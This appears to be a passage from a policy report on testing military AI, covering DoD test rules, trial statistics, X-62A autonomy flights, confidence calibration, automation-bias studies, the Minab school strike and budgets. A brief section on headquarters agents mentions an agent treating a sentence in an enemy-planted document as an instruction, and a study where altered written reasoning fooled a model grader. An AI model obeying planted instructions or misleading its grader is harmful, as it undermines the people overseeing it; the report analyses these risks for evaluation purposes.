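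The most binding document is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers every acquisition pathway, including the middle tier. Several of its rules address the problems above.

Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. The set should include unfamiliar examples as well as ones like the training data, and it should grow over time. Test plans must explain when and how often engineers retrain the model, what regression testing follows, and how changes in performance relate to earlier tests. The program manager must set criteria for when a fielded system needs more testing. Testers must also support monitoring of fielded systems, including ways to return to an earlier version when a new one performs badly. Live-fire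 tests must include attempts to fool the system and to corrupt its data.

The manual doesn't specify a number of trials. Each test team decides how much evidence is enough, so two services could both follow the manual in testing similar drones, with one flying 20 trials and the other 400. Some flexibility makes sense, because testers can't run as many trials on a missile as on a camera. But a company can't tell from the manual how reliable its product must be to pass.

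The biggest gap in the testers' AI manual is that it does not apply to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error toward a goal) or to generative AI, which includes language models. It focuses on software that learns from labeled examples, such as vehicle-recognition software, and the Department of Defense has promised to update it when procedures for the other kinds mature. The language model that ranks targets for a headquarters therefore probably falls outside both the manual and Directive 3000.09. General rules still apply, including the department's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) on operational testing and a companion manual on software, *DoD Manual 5000.96* (2024).

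The other documents are advice:

| Document | Date | Status | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | December 2024 | Binding, with exceptions | Excluded |
| Developmental testing guidebook | February 2025 | Guidance | Left to a later release |
| AI office's four test frameworks | May 2024 | Guidance | No separate treatment in the announcement |
| GenAI Toolkit | December 2024 | Tools that support a policy memo | Covered |

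The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, because their outputs are unpredictable and small changes in input can affect them. Rapid changes to a system also make it harder to generalize from one test to the next. The guidebook recommends involving testers early, making sure that requirements are testable, and using formal methods, which prove mathematically that software obeys a stated rule. A proof covers every case the rule describes, so it doesn't rely on a sample of test cases, but nobody can yet write "recognizes a tank" as a precise rule.

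The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2024), published its four frameworks on 20 May 2024. They cover the model, the people who use it, its connections with other systems, and its performance in realistic operations. The office called them a first step and promised more detailed guidebooks. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes the GenAI Toolkit, which gives leaders of generative AI projects assessments to complete. Such assessments can make a team think about reliability, but they don't provide an independent tester.

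As of 2 December 2026, the Defense Department does not appear to have publicly cancelled the manual. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* still listed the guidebook and Instruction 5000.98 in June 2026, although a log entry doesn't prove that a document remains in force. The department's developmental testing office, DTE&A, was still writing a guidebook for autonomous systems in May 2026. The office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the methods and tools for assessing AI "are still emerging".

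### Getting more from fewer trials

Simulation can get past the limits of a test range. The manual calls for it especially in rare and dangerous conditions, such as a mid-air near miss. Ten thousand simulated successes would show 99.98 percent reliability only inside the simulator. If its programmers never modeled netting over a truck, the drone will do well in every simulated run and badly against netted trucks in the field. Testers therefore need live trials to check the simulator against reality, which is one reason for the rule that simulation alone can't count as an operational test.

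GAO's December 2025 report on test policy found that the rules for the major and middle-tier routes largely don't require digital twins (detailed virtual copies of a weapon that testers can keep updating) or repeated rounds of testing. The rules for the software and urgent routes come somewhat closer to requiring them. DoD fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

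Sequential testing also saves trials, by having testers check the evidence after every trial and stop as soon as it is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic version during the Second World War. Suppose testers want to tell a good drone, right 99 percent of the time, from a poor one, right 90 percent of the time, with about a 10 percent chance of error either way. Each success is 1.1 times as likely from the good drone (0.99 / 0.90), and each failure is 10 times as likely from the poor one (0.10 / 0.01). Starting from 1, the testers multiply by 1.1 after each success and divide by 10 after each failure. They accept the drone when the running product reaches 9 and reject it when the product falls to one-ninth.

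A drone that never fails passes after 24 trials, and the good drone does this almost four times in five. A drone that fails once needs 48 successes to pass, unless the failure comes in the first two trials, in which case it is rejected immediately. A second failure within the first 27 trials also leads to rejection. Testers therefore run few trials on bad drones. The rule already accounts for checking the results after every trial, so nobody can manipulate the outcome by asking for a few more.

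*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a sequential test for failures that nobody has thought of. After each session, testers record whether the system failed and whether they have seen that kind of failure before. They continue until they can bound the chance that a session will produce a new kind of failure. This suits a system like a targeting assistant, whose possible mistakes nobody can list in advance. However, the test requires independent inputs, and in military use an enemy's choices are not independent. A system could also pass while often making a known mistake, so a buyer would also need a limit on how often known mistakes occur.

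Either method would suit the alternative test pathway that Congress created in December 2025, which collects raw data continuously. Testers would still have to write the stopping rule before the data arrive, because otherwise a program could stop collecting when its results happened to look good.

### What the X-62A showed

The best-known test of military autonomy is the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program of the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the program's software went from simulated dogfights to flying a modified F-16, the X-62A, in less than three years, reaching live flight in December 2022. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the team made 21 test flights by September 2023 and ended with the X-62A flying against a jet flown by a human pilot.

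During those flights the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place. Even if all 21 flights had been failure-free and used the same software, they would have demonstrated only about 90 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence. Because the software kept changing, they are weaker evidence than that for the reliability of any one version. The program was meant to test whether machine-learning agents could fly a real fighter safely and how quickly engineers could improve them, and its results on those questions were impressive.

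The engineers could move this fast because a separate safety system could take over if the AI did something dangerous. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours without airworthiness or safety problems. The official also called the flights critical for checking how much live flight differed from the simulator.

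*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes tests of a related safety layer on the same jet in September 2024. The software, called Guardrails, blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft within set limits. A human pilot flew the jet and tried to exceed those limits. Guardrails passed all 14 test points. If these had been 14 repeats of one trial, they would show a reliability of about 85 percent. Because they tested different combinations of limits, they provide less evidence about each combination but cover more of the situations that matter.

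A safety layer can considerably reduce the testing needed. Suppose the requirement is no more than two dangerous outcomes in 1,000 flights. Showing that for the whole aircraft with 90 percent confidence takes 1,151 flawless flights. Alternatively, testers could show that the AI flies safely at least 90 percent of the time, which takes 22 flawless flights, and that the safety layer stops at least 98 percent of dangerous maneuvers, which takes 114 attempts without a failure. If the layer works equally well whatever caused the maneuver, these 136 trials meet the requirement, because 10 percent times 2 percent is 0.2 percent. Combining two results at 90 percent confidence lowers the overall confidence somewhat, but it is still at least 80 percent. Most of the reduction in testing comes from provoking the danger deliberately, as the Guardrails pilot did, rather than waiting for it.

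This helps explain why a military buyer might pay for control before predictability. Limits on altitude and area are numerical, so a company can build software to enforce them, and a tester can try to break that software a hundred times in a week. Nobody can build equally simple software to catch a mislabeled ambulance, because it would have to recognize ambulances better than the drone does.

The X-62A tests also left out the hardest conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the jet didn't use real-world sensors or face contested environments, uncooperative opponents or missions other than air combat. Two follow-on programs planned to address some of these limits, one by using several aircraft with only partial information and the other, VENOM, by using F-16s equipped for operations.

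In later flights under a project called Have Remy, a Lockheed Martin AI practiced evading missiles in the X-62A. According to BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*, students from the Air Force's test pilot school helped define the threats and evaluate the AI's decision logic from the start. The guidebook recommends involving testers early, and doing so probably produces a better system. But a service would still want the final judgment on reliability to come from people who had no part in shaping the software, just as it would want test data the developers had never seen.

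### Agents in a headquarters

The Pentagon plans to use language-model agents well before it has a manual for testing them. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options, and it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing methods could support that promise. It draws on 240 testing practices from 26 mostly American, British and NATO documents, and on interviews with about a dozen specialists.

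They found eight assumptions behind the established methods and argue that agents weaken all of them. Some also underlie the trial formula, such as repeatable behavior and evidence that stays valid until someone changes the system. Others concern what the tester can control. An agent chooses which sources to consult, so two test runs that start alike may use different information. It may also read a document that an enemy planted and treat a sentence in it as an instruction.

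One of their scenarios shows how test evidence can go out of date without a software update. An agent maintains a picture of ships at sea and passes it from one watch officer to the next. Over time, its memory fills with a mix of sightings and its own earlier guesses. This changes its behavior but not its version number, so nothing prompts a retest. Clearing the memory would restore the system that testers approved but lose the continuity that made it useful.

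Groups of agents are even harder to test. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so a tester comparing two such designs might well be measuring noise. Using a second language model to grade the agents' work lets testers cover many more cases, but the grader can also be wrong. In another study they cite, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised the grader's false positives by up to 90 percent.

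The review contains no experiments, and its conclusions come mostly from comparing how agents work with what the methods assume. Classified programs may already have solved some of these problems. The review's main finding is that a program could complete every required test and still know little about how an agent will behave in service. This is still plausible, because the benchmark results on repeated runs are consistent with it.

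Richard and colleagues think testing agents can still support narrow claims, such as that an agent is fit for one stated role, that software blocks it from taking certain actions without approval, or that its results vary between runs by no more than a stated amount. A contract can include claims like these, but it can't require "reliable decision support" in a way that would let a tester fail a system.

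They also recommend that test evidence expire and that a named authority be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. To judge when the evidence is out of date, a unit could keep a frozen copy of the agent that testers approved and regularly run it and the agent in use on the same sample of live inputs. If the watch officer's agent reports a destroyer where the frozen copy reports an unidentified ship, someone should check whether the difference comes from a real sighting or an old guess.

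## Does human judgment need calibrated confidence?

A well-tested system will still make mistakes, and Directive 3000.09 relies partly on people to catch them. People who hold the market view conclude that the military will want AI that accurately shows how sure it is, because an officer can't sensibly judge a machine's answer without knowing how far to trust it. People who hold the control view reply that an officer with an approve button satisfies the rule, even if that officer knows little about how reliable the answer is. Which view is right may depend on what an accurate confidence score would let an officer do.

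### What a calibrated score is

Recognition software usually attaches a score between 0 and 1 to each identification. If the software is calibrated, that score matches how often the label is right, which is what people commonly expect of it, according to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025). Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector labels 300 objects:

| Reported confidence | Objects | Labeled correctly | Actual accuracy | Gap |
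|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, multiplies each gap by its share of the objects and adds the results:

(200/300 × 0.15) + (100/300 × 0.05) ≈ 0.117

On average, the reported confidence is nearly 12 percentage points too high.

A detector can have a low calibration error without being useful. This one is right on 205 of the 300 objects, so if it reported 0.683 for every object, its calibration error would be about zero, but the operator couldn't use the scores to tell a clear identification from a doubtful one. Because calibration error is an average, it can also hide overconfidence on the few objects with the highest scores, which a unit is most likely to attack. If a detector reports 0.97 on only 20 objects in 1,000 and is right on 14 of them, those 20 add just 0.005 to the error.

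### A rule for when to fire

Suppose a commander considers a wrongful engagement 19 times as bad as letting a real target go. Let p be the probability that the identification is right. Firing has an expected loss of 19 × (1 − p), and holding fire has an expected loss of p. Firing is the better choice when

19 × (1 − p) < p, or p > 19/20 = 0.95

If firing at the wrong target is k times as bad as failing to fire at a valid one, the commander's threshold for firing is a k/(k + 1) probability that the target is valid. On an empty stretch of desert, the commander might set k at 5 and fire above 0.83. Near a market, k might be 99 and the threshold 0.99. The commander judges how bad a mistake would be and the machine estimates the probability, so the rule works only if that estimate is accurate.

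Three detectors, each identifying 100 objects, show what happens when it isn't. The losses count one missed target as 1.

| Detector | Reported confidence | Right out of 100 | Loss from firing | Loss from holding | Choice under the 0.95 rule | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.97 | 97 | 57 | 97 | Fire | Fire |
| Overconfident | 0.97 | 85 | 285 | 85 | Fire | Hold |
| Underconfident | 0.90 | 99 | 19 | 99 | Hold | Fire |

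With the overconfident detector, a commander who follows the rule exactly does more than three times as much harm as one who never fires. With the underconfident detector, a commander following the same rule passes up 99 good targets to avoid one mistake. Overconfidence is the more familiar problem. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, cites research that found modern neural networks were poorly calibrated and many of their high-confidence predictions were wrong.

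A detector can also lose its calibration even if its software doesn't change. Suppose testers show it 100 enemy trucks and 100 civilian ones, and it reports 0.95 on 57 of the enemy trucks and 3 of the civilian ones. It is right on 57 of those 60, so the score is accurate. A unit then uses it on a road with ten civilian trucks for every enemy one. Among 100 enemy trucks and 1,000 civilian ones, it will report 0.95 on 57 enemy trucks and about 30 civilian ones, so only about 66 percent of those reports will be right. Engineers can correct the score if they know the mix of traffic, but in a war they often won't know it.

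A commander could in principle learn to correct a confidence score that is wrong in a consistent way. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an online experiment on this kind of learning, with AI confidence signals on four scales, some of them presumably misleading at face value. On each scale, an ideal observer who had learned the pattern could tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones 97 percent of the time. That is an upper limit, and it assumes the observer finds out which answers were right. A drone operator may never find out, and a software update may change the pattern.

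### What an approve button satisfies

Neither the directive nor NSPM-11 calls for calibration. The Responsible AI memo calls for confidence measures, but a program could meet that by displaying the overconfident detector's 0.97 confidence score. A program office may still ask for calibration in a test plan or contract.

A contract could usefully set a requirement for scores near the firing threshold, for example that at least 95 percent of the identifications reported at 0.97 or above be correct. By the trial formula in the previous section, testers would need 45 such identifications without an error to show this at 90 percent confidence. Even a detector whose true accuracy was 97 percent would pass that test only about one time in four, so a fair test would need considerably more identifications. The extra testing is one reason a program office might prefer to buy a button for the operator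 instead.

Calibration is most useful when there are more decisions than people can study. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Suppose ten officers working 12-hour shifts review 1,000 proposed targets, which gives them about seven minutes for each. The AI reports 0.99 confidence on 900 of them and 0.70 on the other 100. If it is calibrated, about 39 proposals are wrong, and 30 of those are among the 100 doubtful ones. The officers could spend an hour on each doubtful proposal and just over a minute on each of the others.

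If the AI instead reports 0.99 on all 1,000 and makes the same 39 mistakes, the officers don't know where to look. If they spent an hour on each of 100 randomly chosen proposals, they would review only about four of the mistakes. An approve button satisfies the rule in both cases, but the officers catch far more errors when the AI's confidence is calibrated. The drawback of calibrated confidence is that a headquarters may stop looking at the 900 confident proposals, nine of which are wrong.

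### Do people follow the machine too readily?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead to errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. If officers were very prone to automation bias, their approval would add little to the machine's answer. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgment.

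Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who reviewed NSPM-11.) Participants judged whether military aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten more rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look. In most of these rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters described the AI or analyst as either extensively tested or still in testing.

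Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent among those with the most. A moderate background seems to make people most willing to defer. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points. These rates measure how much people relied on advice, not how often it misled them, because a changed answer could be an improvement.

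Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. In only the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates, adjusted for skill and background, were 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

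The cadets also responded more to evidence of testing than the public did. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, while the public's rates were nearly the same (11.7 and 11.4 percent). This modestly supports the market view, because evidence of reliability is worth more to a seller if customers respond to it.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make aversion a bigger problem than automation bias. That figure is doubtful because it is supposed to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the paper counts 516 cadet trials, almost as many as all the easier trials with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9 ≈ 524). If the count includes trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed, a cadet who kept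 a correct answer would appear to have rejected correct advice.

The comparison between the groups has weaknesses too. The cadets got 77 percent correct in practice and the public got 52 percent, although the adjusted estimates allow for this. The public also took the survey three years earlier than the cadets. Cadets in a classroom may behave differently from tired officers in a war.

An Israeli study used military personnel and a more realistic task. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments with 2,015 participants and a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the study's three authors, reports the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it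 came from the AI, especially if they expected heavy collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information closed the gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically trust a machine more than a person, but weaker evidence that they catch the machine's mistakes. An officer who approves 80 percent of the analysts' proposals and 70 percent of the AI's is warier of the AI, but might still approve all of its wrong proposals.

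*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. In the first experiment, 135 people watched a rapid series of images marked with enemy or civilian symbols. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave a random opinion, and the participant decided whether to launch a simulated missile. The robot told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

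When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time and their decision about the missile 61.9 percent of the time. Humans made every final decision, but in the cases of disagreement their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent before the advice to 53.8 percent, little better than chance. The task was deliberately ambiguous, and Holbrook and colleagues didn't intend it to resemble real targeting.

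These results conflict less than they seem to. Participants in the aircraft task could compare the picture with a guide, while those in the robot experiment had to rely on memory because the evidence had disappeared from the screen. The participants who gave in to the robot had been less sure of themselves from the start. A calibrated robot would have reported 50 percent confidence every time, so they would have known to ignore it. Calibration therefore probably matters most when an operator can't check the answer independently, as with a target beyond visual range or a summary of thousands of intercepted messages.

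### Whether showing the score helps

Even an accurate confidence score may not improve decisions. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) examined a decision aid for breast cancer. Displaying high confidence raised clinicians' trust slightly and lowered their performance by a small but statistically significant amount, probably because they relied on the aid too much. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers, and its effect varied substantially with the quality of the AI's explanations.

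*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* cites earlier research in which displaying confidence helped people judge when to trust a model but was not enough to improve joint human-AI decisions. It also cites a finding that people sometimes do better when a model appears more confident than it is, which could happen if people tend to underuse good advice. The paper's own method adjusts calibrated scores using prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. This method improved participants' decisions.

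An adjusted display would be a poor basis for the 0.95 rule, though it might suit a weather forecast, because a commander who sets a numerical threshold needs the actual probability. Exaggerated scores would also make it hard for an investigator to work out afterwards what the operator had reason to believe. A service could keep the calibrated score for commanders and records, and test separately which display leads operators to the right action. That would require testing the operator and software together, which costs more than testing the software alone.

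Commanders may also use confidence scores as a rule of engagement. Israel used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza to search databases for suspected combatants. Early reports described operators approving its suggestions in seconds. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on later reporting, think this was probably incorrect, and that the strikes instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If they are right, the main human judgment was choosing a threshold for many strikes, and any error in the scores would have affected all of them.

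### When supervision failed

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery can automatically track aircraft and missiles and sort friendly from hostile ones while its crew supervises. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootdowns partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the system that identifies friendly aircraft. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The Army's established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it easier for the error to lead to a launch.

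The Patriot crews were able to intervene, so the system would have satisfied a rule that required only that ability. A calibrated confidence score might have given the crews a reason to wait if it had been low for the friendly aircraft. But crews trained to accept the automated settings might have ignored a low score, and a high score for a wrong identification would have encouraged them to fire. Better scores would have helped only if crews had also been trained in how to respond to a low one.

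Rejecting a machine's correct output can be just as deadly as trusting a wrong one. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. A rule that gives a person the last word protects against the Patriot's kind of error but still allows this one. An accurate confidence score could reduce both by helping a crew judge when to trust the machine.

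### What the 2026 targeting doctrine expects of people

The targeting doctrine of April 2026 anticipates AI that starts actions while people monitor it. According to NDTV, the doctrine contrasts this with current systems, in which a human in the loop "initiates actions". It also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require the military to adopt "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine isn't secret, but the Pentagon hasn't published it. Bloomberg reported on its contents after reviewing a copy.

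The doctrine also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and notes that algorithms can process far more intelligence than humans can, and far faster. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting cautions that automation can't replace human thinking. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply them.

The warning is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much reliance is too much. That depends on how often the AI is right in cases like the one the officer is judging. An officer who approves each strike can ask for more evidence before it happens. One who monitors strikes that the AI has started has only seconds to decide whether to stop them, and will probably need a more reliable indication of the AI's uncertainty. The change from approving strikes to monitoring them should therefore make calibration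 more valuable, although the published accounts of the doctrine don't mention it.

Officials say people still make the decisions. Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". According to Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI is not making lethal ones. Lyngaas adds that US law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but places no explicit limit on the use of AI in the steps leading to a strike.

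These assurances are compatible with almost any quality of judgment, since they would be accurate whether an officer spent an hour on a target or ten seconds. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western militaries can't keep their present standard of oversight while AI proposes targets at machine speed. It recommends redesigning oversight, with allied governments agreeing in advance which judgments must remain human.

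Calibration could help with that division of work, but only for questions that have a checkable answer. Engineers can compare scores with results when the question is whether an object is a radar, but not when it is whether the radar is worth the risk to the apartment block beside it. Shereshevsky worries more about the second kind of question. He gives the example of human analysts who identify 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI that generates 50 in a day. Armed forces have often refrained from attacking everything the law allowed, partly because they couldn't find it all. An AI that was right about every target would remove that restraint faster than one that made mistakes.

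Language models make calibration harder even for factual questions. Military Strategy Magazine reports that in US Army War College experiments with staff officers of a theater army, language models could not compute reliably and lacked real geospatial reasoning and dependable long-term memory. A planner might receive a fluent paragraph that contains a wrong distance with no confidence score attached. Testers could ask a model for a probability for each factual claim and check the claims as they would a detector's labels, but someone would have to know the right answers.

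### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials reported at least 168 deaths, and a later UN mission reported 157. Most of the dead were children. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform with Anthropic's Claude built in, so members of Congress asked whether AI had identified the school as a target.

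The best-supported explanation for the Minab school strike begins with an outdated US targeting record. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had been inside its compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's account of a Pentagon inquiry, the US database still listed the site as military. An analyst reportedly noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Former military officials cited by Military Times blamed people, not AI, for feeding Maven outdated data.

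AI's role is less clear. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, also relaying Bloomberg, reports that Pentagon investigators found heavy dependence on AI, faulty intelligence and dated imagery among the causes. Officials said the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to check targets, and also pointed to cuts in civilian-protection staff. Some personnel at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

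EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target. The New Indian Express notes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack it. Retired General David Petraeus said he believes a person made the final decision. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, so the public accounts rest mainly on unnamed officials.

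If those officials are right about Central Command, its staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. The West Point experiment couldn't measure that kind of error, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Low rates of following wrong advice in a classroom therefore offer little reassurance about Minab.

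A calibrated recognition score wouldn't necessarily have prevented the strike either. Software can be right about 97 percent of the sites it scores at 0.97 and still be wrong about a particular school, especially if it treats the database entry as fact. A better system would lower its confidence as a record aged. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 percent of the military sites checked within the past year are wrongly listed, and 15 percent of those unchecked for ten years. A calibrated system would report at most 0.98 for the first group and 0.85 for the second. Under the 0.95 rule, a commander could attack a site in the first group but would have to order a new look at one in the second.

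Minab seems to have prompted work on something similar. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir had since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed. The published accounts don't mention whether the Pentagon asked for the tools or whether anyone has measured how often their warnings are right.

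## Does money follow the requirements?

A directive can require reliable weapons, and commanders can want them, without anyone paying extra for them. Budgets and contracts are the best public evidence of what DoD will pay for, but news reports often mix up requests, appropriations, and contract ceilings. A request is what the administration asks Congress for, and an appropriation is what Congress approves. A contract ceiling is the most the government can spend under an agreement, and actual spending may be far lower.

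### The budget for autonomous systems

The most striking request is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which DoD set up in 2025. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and that DoD requested up to $54.6 billion for it in fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes the group as a little-known office that works with US commandos to test and evaluate systems. With $54.6 billion, its main work would change to buying systems.

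Congress has not approved this money. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), most of it depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending bills by a simple majority. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* puts the whole reconciliation request at $350 billion. The request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion to expand drone production, which presumably overlaps heavily with the group's $54.6 billion.

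As of mid-October, the House had made room for only $60 billion of defense spending through reconciliation, mostly for munitions and current conflicts, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). The Senate had stalled, and Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026) reports that the government was running on stopgap funding. Defense Daily called the prospects for another Republican-led reconciliation bill tenuous, partly because leading Republican appropriators object to funding major Pentagon priorities this way. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* describes a regular defense bill, also not yet law, with an additional $3 billion for the group, about a twentieth of the request.

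According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*, Emil Michael said that if Congress refuses the funding, DoD would consider giving up some of its more expensive conventional weapons to keep funding cheap drones and autonomous systems. This shows how much DoD wants these weapons.

Both the amount of money and whether it recurs matter for reliability. Hegseth wants the $50 billion as a one-time investment. The Senate Appropriations Committee objects to paying for lasting needs this way in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, arguing that "the surest way to demonstrate consistent demand is consistent budgeting". It adds that DoD had committed only half of the money from the 2025 reconciliation act almost a year after Congress passed it. The committee was mainly concerned with munitions and factories, but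 its argument applies at least as well to dependable software. A company may need several years to collect difficult test cases and improve its model, and it can recover that cost only if orders continue, so a single large purchase favors companies that can deliver now.

### What DoD spends on testing

No public budget line shows what DoD spends on testing AI. Its fiscal 2027 request includes $343.7 billion for "research, development, test, and evaluation", according to the Congressional Research Service, but that category covers the development of nearly every new weapon and doesn't list AI testing separately.

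The closest comparison is between two smaller budget lines from fiscal 2026. The Defense Department requested $37.4 million for Pentagon-level support of developmental testing, cybersecurity testing and engineering assessments across the department, according to *Development Test and Evaluation*, a DoD document copied on the budget-data site HigherGov. It requested $582.6 million, nearly 16 times as much, to speed the adoption of AI and autonomy, according to HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities*.

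That ratio is suggestive but unreliable. The testing line covers ships and missiles as well as AI, and the adoption line pays for shared tools, some of which may help testers. Most importantly, programs pay for their own tests, so most test spending is spread across hundreds of other budgets or included in contractors' prices.

| Item | Fiscal year | Amount | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
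| Autonomous Warfare Group | 2026 | $225.9 million | Received |
| Autonomous Warfare Group | 2027 | Up to $54.6 billion | Request, mostly through reconciliation |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure | 2027 | $46 billion | Request through reconciliation |
| AI and autonomy adoption (Alpha-1) | 2026 | $582.6 million | Request |
| Pentagon-level developmental testing, all systems | 2026 | $37.4 million | Request |
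| Research on test technology, all systems | 2027 | $250.2 million | Projection made in March 2023 |
| Agreements with four leading AI companies | Signed July 2025 | Up to $200 million each | Contract ceilings |

The projection for test technology comes from the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Science and Technology* (2023), and DoD may have requested a different amount since. Funding for assurance work at the Pentagon's AI office is even harder to trace. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* lists trials of a Responsible AI toolkit and new tools for testing safety and performance, but DoD is combining the funding for this work with that of other activities.

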